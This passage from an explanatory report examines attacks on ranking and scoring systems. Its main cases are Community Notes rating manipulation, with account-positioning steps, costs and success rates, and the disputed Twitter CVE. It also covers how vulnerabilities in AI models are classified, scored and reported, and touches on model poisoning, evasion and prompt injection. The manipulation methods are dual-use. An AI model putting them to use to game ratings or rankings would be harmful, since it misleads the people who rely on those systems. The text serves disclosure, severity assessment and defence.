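| Monitoring | An alert when five new accounts report the same listing in a week, and a weekly check of 50 random listings that lost a place after reports |
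| Owner | The head of search ranking, who has accepted the risk in writing |
| Next test | 1 March, or earlier if the site changes the weight of reports, the sign-up rules or the type of model |

The random check matters because an attacker who knows about the alert can avoid it by using fewer than five new accounts. The owner should be one named person with the authority to change the system or switch off the signal. That person accepts the risk for the company, but seller C bears most of the loss, so the entry should also include how C can appeal and how quickly the site will restore a listing that false reports pushed down.

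Repeating the full test after each Sunday's retraining would take a lot of resources. The operator can instead run a small set of saved attacks on each new model before releasing it, and repeat the full test if the attacks' success rate is above or below the recorded interval.

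## How were attacks on Community Notes documented, from path to fix?

Community Notes is X's system for fact-checks written by users. A contributor proposes a short note under a post that may be misleading, other contributors rate the note, and a scoring model determines whether everyone sees it. X displays about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

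X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so an outsider can run the model on their own computer, add false ratings and see the new scores. Researchers at Stanford University and X used this access to study how an attacker could get weak notes displayed. A group led from Indiana University ran the same code on invented ratings to study how attackers could keep good notes hidden.

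### Why opposed raters count for more

The model treats a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts each rating as

predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The factors are positions on a single scale that the model learns from who agrees with whom. This scale usually follows political orientation. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The note term measures the approval that neither the rater's generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X displays a note if its term is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

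The model fits values that predict the ratings well, but it also penalizes large values. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as about nine extra ratings pulling it toward zero. The penalty on the note factor is one fifth as strong.

Suppose 20 contributors with a factor of 0.5 all rate a note helpful. If the global mean and the rater terms are each 0.17, which is typical, the note term and the factors have to explain the remaining 0.66 of each rating. With the raters' values held fixed, the model minimizes

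20 × (0.66 − n − 0.5f)² + 9n² + 1.8f²

where n is the note term and f is the note factor. The result is n = 0.24 and f = 0.61, so the note stays hidden. The same calculation for other sets of ratings gives:

| Ratings | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful from raters at 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 24 helpful from raters at 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 helpful from raters at 0.5 and 10 from raters at −0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
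| 20 helpful from raters at 0.5 and 4 from raters at −0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 20 helpful from raters at 0.5 and 1 not helpful from a rater at 1 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Approval from twenty raters split between the two sides gets the note displayed, because no single viewpoint explains approval from both. If only raters at 0.5 approve, the note term stays below the 0.30 threshold however many there are, because the model can fit their approval at a lower penalty with the note factor. But four accounts at −0.4 are enough to lift the same note over the threshold.

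More strangely, the last row shows a "not helpful" rating raising the note term. The model in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, with the raters' factors on the horizontal axis, and the note term is the line's height where the factor is zero. A low rating from a rater at the far right of that axis tilts the line down on that side and up at zero.

### Giving an account a viewpoint

The model calculates an account's factor from the account's past ratings, so an attacker can influence the factor indirectly by choosing those ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested how far someone could exploit this. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but have an interest in showing that their fix works.

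The attacker first chooses a position, such as −0.4. For each existing note, the attacker uses the model's formula to predict how a person at that position would rate it, then submits the closest of the three possible ratings. The formula requires the note's own term and factor, which the attacker cannot yet calculate for a new note because X releases ratings two days late. Selvam and colleagues therefore used a small neural network to predict both values from the note's text. They trained it on notes written up to September 2024 and tested it on notes from November 2024 to January 2025.

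The researchers then simulated 100 accounts with target positions spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes. They added these ratings to X's real data and ran the model, which placed the accounts between −0.4 and 0.4.

Once the accounts have their positions, they all rate the target note, usually as helpful. To find out how many ratings this takes, Selvam and colleagues used X's data release of 29 January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They examined notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. For each note, they calculated which single extra rating would raise the note term most, added it, recalculated the note's values and repeated the process until the term passed 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

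| Note term before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be lifted this way. That figure assumes accounts anywhere between −1 and 1, the range of real contributors. The safer figure to report is 7.0%, which is based on the range the simulated accounts actually reached.

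"Lower-quality" here means that a note scored below the median. The researchers did not check whether the notes were false, and some were probably good notes with too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the core model's other conditions but scored below the required 0.40. About a third of them would pass if they received enough additional ratings like those they already had.

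Selvam and colleagues do not report a control run that adds the same number of helpful ratings from randomly chosen contributors. If such a run lifted, say, 5% of the lower half, the attacker's positioning would account for only 2 of the 7 percentage points.

They also tested the two parts of the attack separately. The calculation for the target notes assumes accounts in the best positions instead of using the 100 simulated ones. This probably makes little difference, because with accounts up to 0.15 away from the best position, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99% of cases.

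Selvam and colleagues estimate that the attack costs $30.50 per note. This covers a $3 monthly phone plan for each of ten accounts, plus ten ratings at 5 cents of labor each. It leaves out the ratings that give the accounts their positions, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account unless the attacker automated them. It also covers only one month, although accounts must be six months old before they can rate notes. One person could still afford several times the estimate, and the attacker can reuse the accounts.

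### The safeguards left out of the test

The experiment did not include the other checks that X runs on top of the core model. One requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, which the attack supplies by design. Another recalculates the score without the most active 0.1% of raters, so it would mainly affect accounts that an attacker uses many times.

The check most likely to catch the attack looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often. X extended it in May 2025 to cover coordination between the people who write notes and those who rate them, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). If the model finds an abnormal pattern, those ratings no longer help a note reach helpful status. Ten accounts that cooperate only once are hard to detect this way, but the pattern becomes clearer with each note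 they attack together.

A displayed note also attracts new ratings, so a weak one may soon disappear again. But Selvam and colleagues did not use every advantage available to an attacker. For example, an account that has rated most notes harshly gets a low rater term, so its helpful ratings count for more.

The system has also changed since January 2025. Laprevotte describes a second scoring model, in use since late 2025, that can display notes with fewer ratings. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The share of notes an attacker could lift today may therefore differ from 7.0%.

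### Asking people who did not choose the note

The attack works only if the attacker's accounts can rate the note they want to promote. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". The population-sample filter, which X deployed as a result of this research, recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X requested. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X does not display the note.

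The evidence that the filter works is an argument about cost. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each one selected. Getting ten requested ratings would therefore take about 1,000 accounts, or $3,000 a month in phone plans. The 1% is an example, not X's actual sampling rate. Selvam and colleagues do not report how many attacks succeeded with and without the filter.

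Outsiders could run that retest because X has released the filter's code. They would attack the same saved notes with the filter off and on, and count how many notes qualify for display each time. They should also check how many good notes the filter delays, because a score based on a few requested ratings can be far off by chance.

An attacker who knows how the filter works could add false praise to a good note, pushing its overall score far above its score from requested ratings, which might stop X from displaying it. The retest should include this attack. It should also cover attacks on notes already on display, because the filter as described only stops notes from reaching helpful status and does not protect displayed notes from being voted down.

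Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the core model instead. Their version estimates how closely each contributor's ratings follow the quality of notes, after allowing for viewpoint, and gives less weight to those whose ratings follow it poorly. They tested it on 45 million real ratings with simulated attackers added. The attacks moved the targeted notes' scores substantially less than under the standard model.

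This might not stop the accounts in *Gaming Consensus*. They build their histories by rating each note as a plausible person would, taking its quality into account, so the new model might treat them as reliable. Goyal and colleagues' theoretical argument covers what they call naive attacks.

### Voting good notes down

Attackers can also use ratings to hide a note. Selvam and colleagues calculated that a handful of ratings would push the scores of many displayed notes below 0.40, although X sometimes keeps a note up until its score falls below 0.39.

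Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of attack on a larger scale in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint. The raters produced about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as on X. Honest raters followed the model's own formula, with some randomness. Bad raters rated weak notes the same way, but swapped "helpful" and "not helpful" for notes good enough to display. The researchers then ran X's public code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values.

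Even without bad raters, the model hid roughly 30–40% of the good notes. The effect of bad raters depended on what they attacked:

- When they voted down all good notes, without coordinating, about 12% of raters were enough to hide every one.
- When they voted down only good notes from one side, it took about 20%. The other side's notes were unaffected.
- When honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, between 5% and 19% could hide nine in ten of the targeted good notes.

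The 20% figure is an average over 100 simulated datasets. The 12% figure is less certain because it comes from a single dataset for each setting.

X has a filter that should remove such raters by discarding the ratings of contributors who agree with the final status of notes less than two thirds of the time. For notes written since May 2022, a rating generally counts toward this agreement rate only if the contributor made it before the note received its first status, according to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*. This keeps contributors from earning a good record by copying decisions already made.

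In the simulation, the filter removed most bad raters when they made up less than about 10% of all raters. At about 12%, they began to change the final statuses, so their ratings agreed with the outcome and the filter kept them. When bad raters targeted one side, most of the raters the filter removed were honest. Turning the filter off made little difference to the results.

### Ten accounts or a fifth of all raters

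Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings can be enough to attack one note, while Truong and colleagues found that an attack takes 5–20% of all raters. X had about 1.15 million raters in the data Truong and colleagues used, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. The results are compatible because ten accounts can concentrate on one note from carefully chosen positions. The bad raters that Truong and colleagues simulated had no chosen positions, received their notes largely at random, and had to hide thousands of notes at once.

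The two methods also prove different things, because Selvam and colleagues replayed real records with false ratings added, while Truong and colleagues simulated everything.

| Question | Simulation | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Was the note truly good or bad? | Known, because the researchers decided it | Unknown; a low score stands in for poor quality |
| Do honest ratings come from real people? | No, a formula generates them | Yes |
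| How many ratings does it take to change one real note? | Cannot show this | Fewer than ten for some notes |
| Can a group hide one side's notes? | Yes, under the assumed behavior | Not tested |
| Do people react when a note appears or disappears? | Not included | Not included |

A simulation is better for counting wrong decisions, because counting them requires a correct answer for every note. But its percentages depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people rate. Truong and colleagues matched the overall mix of ratings on X, but many combinations of settings produce the same mix. The replay avoids most of these assumptions and identifies actual notes at risk, but it cannot show that displaying any of them would have been a mistake.

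### A call for votes on Telegram

Neither study observed a real attack, but CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes an attempted one. In March 2025, the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note corrected the channel's own X post about Jacqueline Kennedy and had reached helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. It lost that status about 24 hours after the call. CJR's reporters found at least twenty similar calls by this channel and one other.

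The message proves that someone tried to manipulate the ratings, but not that the attempt worked. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential accounts were more likely to disappear. At the overall rate of 30.2%, about six of the 21 notes in CJR's count would be expected to disappear if all 21 had been displayed.

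Ratings also change once a note appears, even without an organized campaign. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings rises sharply and that people who usually disagree with the note's author become more negative. An investigator could separate the call's effect from this reaction by comparing ratings in the hours before and after the call with those of similar notes that nobody campaigned against.

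This attack was also simpler than the one in *Gaming Consensus*. The channel appealed to real people, and there is no sign that anyone had first given their accounts opposing viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues say they wanted to find such weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and they report no real attack.

The effect on readers is uncertain too. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%, but adds that notes have tended to appear after about 80% of a post's engagement. As a rough illustration, a post that would get 1,000 reshares without a note might get 800 before one appears. If the note would have halved the remaining 200, keeping it hidden would add about 100 reshares. No comparable estimate exists for weak notes that an attacker gets displayed.

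### The finding on one page

The finding below covers the attack that gets weak notes displayed. Each step of the attack path is marked as observed, inferred or assumed, as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | One person's accounts can imitate the agreement between opposed raters that a note needs for display |
| Component | The core scoring model of Community Notes, tested offline on data released on 29 January 2025 |
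| Security policy | Implied: accounts that one person controls must not count as people with different viewpoints. X's rules also ban coordinated manipulation |
| Preconditions | Fewer than ten accounts for some notes, each six months old, with a verified phone number and about 100 past ratings |
| Budget | About $80 for ten accounts, with one month of phone service and manual rating |
| Path: position | Past ratings place the accounts on both sides of the scale. Observed offline for 100 simulated accounts |
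| Path: score | The accounts rate a note and its term passes 0.40. Inferred from calculations on real notes, for 7.0% of those in the lower half |
| Path: display | X shows the note to everyone. Assumed, because the test left out the other safeguards |
| Path: readers | People trust or share the post less because of a weak note. Assumed |
| Control run | The same notes without the added ratings. Still needed: the same number of ratings from randomly chosen contributors |
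| Consequence | Weak notes could appear under accurate posts. Nobody has counted how many of the notes at risk are false |
| Root cause | The model infers a person's viewpoint from ratings that the person is free to choose |
| Fix | The population-sample filter. This is a mitigation, because it raises the number of accounts needed but leaves the core model unchanged |
| Retest | Selvam and colleagues report none. Proposed: run the attack and both controls through the complete current system, with the filter off and on |
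| Pass mark | With the filter on, the attack lifts no more notes than random contributors do, and the filter blocks few good notes |
| Not shown | Use by real attackers, success against the complete system, and any effect on readers |

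## Is such an attack a vulnerability, how severe is it, and who records it?

In April 2023, an attack on a ranking system, Twitter's recommendation algorithm, received the identifier CVE-2023-29218. Twitter had published the algorithm's code at the end of March. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attackers could lower an account's reputation score by arranging for several other accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it. NVD classes this as a denial of service and reports that attackers did it in March and April 2023.

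Twitter replied that letting people affect ranking with these negative signals was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". On 2 June, MITRE marked the record as disputed but kept it in the catalogue, with Twitter's reply next to the original description.

### Evidence that could settle the Twitter dispute

Twitter's reply doesn't settle whether the attack exploits a vulnerability. The company clearly meant a block to count against the blocked account, but it may not have meant fifty accounts run by one person to count as fifty people. Under CERT/CC's definition, a deliberate design can still be a vulnerability if it allows someone to violate a security policy. Resolving the dispute therefore requires evidence of what the system did and what Twitter wanted to prevent.

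| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do the signals lower the score? | Running the published code with and without them |
| Does the score take coordination into account? | The same number of blocks from linked accounts and from unrelated ones |
| Does the target lose its audience? | Views of the target's posts before and after, compared with similar accounts |
| Did attackers do this in March and April 2023? | Twitter's logs, with accounts and times |
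| Did it violate Twitter's policy? | The terms of use on that date, design documents, or code that discounts linked accounts |

An outsider could run the first two tests on the published code with invented accounts. NVD lists the affected version as a specific state of that code, which is more precise than most findings about ranking systems can be. But the live site may have used other settings or extra safeguards, so the tests would support only an inference about it.

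If blocks from linked and unrelated accounts have the same effect on the score, the score ignores coordination. Only the evidence about policy can show whether it should. If Twitter's engineers had decided to count every block in full, whoever sent it, the attackers would have violated no security policy, however unfair the result. If Twitter instead discarded blocks from linked accounts elsewhere on the site, it had an implied rule against counting them, which the reputation score failed to enforce.

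Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, a vendor cannot end such a dispute by denying the problem. The organizations that assign identifiers should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but no matching rule covers a denial. If an organization cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the problem under one name. A CVE record is therefore weaker proof of a vulnerability than many readers may assume. The program issued a newer edition of the rules in August 2026, so a reviewer should check the current wording before relying on a rule.

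Under another 2024 rule, overwhelming a service by brute force should not count as a vulnerability, but the lack of a common defense against it may. This distinction suggests a way to narrow the Twitter case. An attack that needs ten thousand accounts to hurt the target resembles brute force, but if twelve linked accounts are enough, the missing check for linked accounts looks more like a vulnerability. The record does not include the number of accounts.

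Disputes can also remain unresolved indefinitely. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed what to do about permanently disputed records. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred showing both sides and letting readers decide what to do in their own circumstances, as the Twitter record does now.

### The model or the software around it?

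Even people who agree that an attack exposes a vulnerability may disagree about which component is vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs should usually be assigned to the software that loads and uses a model. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database runs the attacker's query as designed and the fault lies in the application that passed it on. Similarly, it argues, a model given a deceptive input applies its weights as trained, and the fault lies in the application that failed to detect the input or limit access. It makes the same argument about copying a model by querying it.

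NVIDIA suggests asking two questions before assigning a CVE to a model. Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, because attackers with unrestricted access can fool or copy any model.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data. If an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, the resulting weights are an identifiable file with a defect that others can reproduce. A CVE could help users check whether they have that file. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where data and models come from.

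The general argument fits seller D's false reports in the invented marketplace, because the fault lies in the rule for counting reports, which is part of the software around the model. The exception fits less well. The false reports do poison the model, but nobody outside the marketplace downloads its weights, and the operator replaces them every Sunday, so an identifier for one week's weights would help nobody.

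Cylance's antivirus software is a harder case for NVIDIA, because its weakness to text from one video game was specific to one model and at least partly fixable. NVIDIA could reply that the CVE should go to the antivirus product rather than to the model inside it. That distinction would make little practical difference for a detector that customers buy as a single product, but it matters more for a model that many companies download and build into their own software.

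NVIDIA also relies on the narrower of the CVE Program's two definitions. The broader one, which covers violations of a security policy, applies more directly to attacks like seller D's. NVIDIA publishes both models and frameworks, so it has an interest in which of them receive CVEs, though that interest doesn't clearly favor either.

### A CVE for gradient descent

In 2020, Spring and colleagues asked, conversely, what would happen if learning algorithms themselves received CVEs. Their example was VU#425163, a CERT/CC note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. According to the note, attackers can make such classifiers give arbitrary wrong answers. The note has a CERT/CC identifier but no CVE.

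Spring and colleagues went through the CVE rules then in force and found a plausible violation of a security policy, since an attacker could push a classifier's error rate above what its owner accepts. They also expected real harm in at least some systems. The rules required a single identifier for a shared design that nobody can use securely. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules, taken literally, supported one CVE for gradient descent. Computer arithmetic with decimal fractions also causes security problems, but programmers know how to handle it safely, so each program that gets it wrong receives its own CVE.

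Several of the researchers and CERT/CC's analysts still preferred to treat the problem as a general weakness. MITRE lists these separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes types of mistakes instead of flaws in particular products. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for a fix. Some models trained with it never receive input from an attacker. A CVE would also create work that nobody could finish, because many organizations require their staff to fix every vulnerability that has one.

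The CWE list includes CWE-1039, for recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle deliberately altered inputs. But NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry for the Proof Pudding attack on Proofpoint's email filter, uses CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", and the Twitter entry lists no specific weakness. A search for CWE-1039 would miss both.

Such records are hard to count for the same reason. Cattell and colleagues listed only two CVEs for machine-learning systems in 2024 and omitted Twitter's. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used several AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI problems, supply-chain problems and attacks on models.

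### A CVE for one trained model

In their second thought experiment, Spring and colleagues considered giving CVEs to trained models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two models for detecting people in images. A CVE for gradient descent could offer only general advice, but a CVE for one of these models could include specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one.

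The drawback is the number of records. In 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so every new model would have started with an open CVE. Many models are also nearly identical, and someone would have to decide which ones share an identifier. Spring and colleagues feared that researchers would stop sharing models if a CVE made their work look bad. They made no final recommendation for either kind of CVE.

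They also noted that some models might be too short-lived to deserve a CVE, although the CVE rules set no minimum lifetime. The marketplace's model lasts a week, so a record of it would soon be out of date. A record of the rule for counting reports would remain useful after each retraining.

### Guidance from the CVE Program

An AI working group in the CVE Program is trying to settle such questions. By October 2025 it had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products with AI, and its view was close to NVIDIA's. According to the CVE Board's minutes, the group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The draft focused on prompt injection and on bugs in software that loads model files, which can let a file run an attacker's code. Neither category covers false clicks or reports. The board had not yet decided whether to publish the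 guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

*No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of the group's early conclusions. A prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally should not receive a CVE, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions can. In July 2026, the CVE Program held a forum on using AI to find vulnerabilities. The program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes to the program.

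Under the 2024 rules, getting past a detector, such as a spam filter or antivirus product, should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. This exception could apply if a vendor advertises that its product detects Mimikatz, the password-stealing tool, and the product misses a copy with added game text. It probably would not apply if the vendor promised only to stop most malware. A reviewer should therefore save the vendor's claims along with the test results.

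The same rules forbid refusing a CVE solely because a product uses machine learning or runs in the cloud. They favor assigning one if the vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor need to act. A CVE was more useful for Proof Pudding than it would be for seller D's attack, partly because Proofpoint's customers had to change their settings, while the marketplace's sellers have nothing to install. The rules also advise against CVEs for products that were never publicly available, which might exclude a bank's in-house credit model.

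### How Twitter got 7.5 and Proof Pudding 3.7

A CVE identifies a problem, while CVSS rates its severity from 0 to 10. The base score in CVSS 3.1 combines the damage an attack does with how easy it is. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* set out the calculation. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, it is

base score = impact + exploitability

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

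The formula caps the base score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. AV is the attack's route, AC is its complexity, PR is the privileges the attacker needs, and UI is whether another person has to do something, such as click a link.

For Twitter, NVD assumed an attack over the internet (0.85) with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no action by another person (0.85). It counted a high loss of availability and no other loss:

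impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The assessment of Proof Pudding, listed in Secualive's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), differs in two ways. The complexity is high (0.44), and the only damage is a low loss of confidentiality:

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

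The total is 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7.

Neither assessment includes a loss of integrity, although both attacks manipulate scores. Proof Pudding's rating reflects the leak of scores in email headers, not the malicious emails that later received better scores. Recording the same level of loss under integrity instead of confidentiality would not change the severity rating, because the formula multiplies the terms for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A single high loss in any of the three gives 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

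Other choices do change the result:

| Assessment | Twitter | Proof Pudding |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| The same loss, labelled as integrity | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| An equal loss of integrity added | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| The other level of complexity | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| The other size of loss | 5.3 | 5.9 |

The Twitter score depends heavily on two debatable choices. The attack requires several coordinated accounts, so an analyst could call its complexity high. The only effect listed in the record is a reduced reputation score, so the loss of availability might be low. With both changes, Twitter's score would also be 3.7. An analyst could make these choices on better grounds with measurements of how many accounts the attack takes and how many views the target loses.

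The label does matter in CVSS's environmental score, which an organization can calculate for its own circumstances. The organization can weight each kind of loss at 0.5, 1 or 1.5. If a company weights integrity at 1.5 and availability at 0.5, the Twitter attack would score 9.3 as a loss of integrity but only 5.7 as a loss of availability. A wrong label could therefore put the attack much lower on the company's list of repairs.

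Analysts using CVSS are also meant to assume a reasonable worst case, which is hard to define for something with many uses. When Spring and colleagues scored gradient descent, they had to consider cars as well as spam filters, and they arrived at 10.0. They doubted that CVSS suited such cases. Ranking systems have a similar problem, because the base score is the same whether an attack hides a hobbyist's posts or a candidate's posts before an election.

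### Two attacks on the blanket listings

Microsoft has its own severity table for AI systems. In the November 2024 version, the severity of an evasion attack depends on what else it lets the attacker do. An attack that lets them steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges is rated critical if it requires no action from anyone else, and important if it does. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

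Poisoning has critical severity if the model makes decisions about other users or produces content they see directly, and low severity if the model affects only the attacker.

These rules give very different results for seller D's two attacks. Adding "cashmere" to the title of a wool blanket changes the model's output, so it is a content-related issue. Sending false reports against listing C poisons a model that makes decisions about other sellers, so it is critical.

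CVSS ranks them in the opposite order. Suppose both cause a low loss of integrity and require an ordinary seller's account, which counts as low privileges (0.62). The false reports also have high attack complexity, because D needs twelve accounts and has to use them before Sunday.

| Method | "Cashmere" in the title | False reports against C |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft's table | Content-related issue | Critical |
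| Consequence to measure | Buyers who overpay for wool | Sales that C loses |

Neither method measures the harm. "Critical" seems too strong when one blanket drops from third place to fourth, while "content-related issue" could describe a false claim that costs thousands of buyers money. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is and reserves the right to classify unlisted problems at its discretion, so its final rating could differ.

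The table is especially hard to apply to detectors. An attacker who alters a malicious file so that a model classifies it as safe has only manipulated the output, but that output is a security decision. A reviewer should describe what happens next, such as the file running on a customer's computer, so that the recipient does not treat the finding as a complaint about content.

Copying a model can also get a very different rating from Microsoft than under CVSS. Microsoft rates the severity as critical if the attacker makes a functionally equivalent copy of a model whose design or weights are confidential. Proof Pudding involved a copy and scored 3.7 under CVSS. However, that copy predicted only one of Proofpoint's interim scores, so it might not meet Microsoft's accuracy requirement.

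### Questions for a model that ranks reviews

FRAME, the risk-assessment method by Shapira and colleagues, takes more account of the particular system and attacker. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and a language model adapts the general questions to the system. One of the six systems used to test FRAME scored customer feedback for an online shop. For a model that ranks product reviews, the questions might become:

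| What FRAME asks about | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Changing inputs while the model is in use | How easily can a customer edit a review and check its new position? |
| Changing training data | Do votes on reviews become training data, and can one person vote several times? |
| Feedback from the model | Does the customer see a score, only the order, or nothing? |
| Harm from a wrong output for a chosen input | How bad is it if one dishonest review reaches the top? |

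FRAME converts the answers to numbers from 0 to 1. For an attack that takes place entirely online, the risk is

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

Suppose the feasibility of posting false reviews is 0.7 and the impact is 0.8. If published attacks on similar systems succeed 60% of the time, the risk is 3.4. If the reviewer's own test succeeds 20% of the time, the risk falls to 1.1.

FRAME takes its success rates from published research, which may be a poor guide to ranking systems. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in its database. If FRAME finds no close match, it averages results from less similar systems and gives them less weight. A language model extracted the data from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. A reviewer who has tested the system directly should use the test result instead of FRAME's estimate.

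The published formula for impact also seems to contain an error. If an attack has two effects with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the formula gives (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.5) = 0.1. More severe effects would therefore lower the impact, but according to Shapira and colleagues, more severe effects should raise it. The intended formula probably subtracts this product from 1, which gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

FRAME adjusts each attack's feasibility relative to the other attacks on its list, so its scores are better for prioritizing attacks on one system than for comparing two companies. OWASP has also started an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its 2025 draft adjusts a CVSS score for features of AI agents, such as their autonomy and use of tools, so it is less useful for a model that only ranks reviews.

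### Writing down what the model is for

A reviewer can avoid part of the argument over whether an attack is a vulnerability by reporting a flaw instead. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. They propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure, in which the vendor first publishes the model's intent and scope. The intent includes the model's purpose and measurable targets, such as a malware detector's acceptable error rates. The scope lists known problems that the vendor will not fix soon. In one of their examples, a detector's vendor has no plans to address packing, a way of compressing or disguising a program.

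A reporter then submits one or more inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs violate the published description. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behavior falls within the scope and violates the intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to the independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the vendor does not want to show the reporter.

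Such a description would have helped in the Twitter case. If Twitter had stated that accounts controlled by one person must not count as several people, the argument could have focused on whether they were counted that way. But the vendor writes the description and could exclude coordinated blocking from the scope. Cattell and colleagues would expand the scope to cover common uses the vendor did not anticipate, but this might not cover a known attack the vendor chose to leave out.

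The required examples also suit evasion better than poisoning. For evasion, a reviewer can submit a malicious file and the detector's answer, "benign". For the false reports against C, no single input has an obviously wrong output, so the reviewer would have to submit the whole experiment, including the retraining run without the false reports.

### How often does the bad output appear?

In the template that Longpre and Appel presented in 2025, the reporter lists the affected system, the times of the tests, steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. The template also has tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the reporter should include statistical measures of how often relevant prompts produce undesirable outputs.

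For a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, that frequency may be enough. For a ranking model, the reviewer should add the result of the control run. D's "cashmere" title reached the top ten in 32% of searches, but that figure means little without knowing that the original title did so in 9%. For the false reports, the number of prompts matters less than the number of accounts, reports and retraining runs.

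The policy field is useful because it requires the reviewer to state which rule the attack breaks, even if the rule is only implied.

### One form, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to several organizations. The four forms run by AI developers accepted reports only about the developer's own systems. The total number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether a reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

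The FLARE-AI reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The third is about child sexual abuse material, which the form does not accept because even possessing it may be a crime. The answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear, and only six are required. Reporters can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose who receives it.

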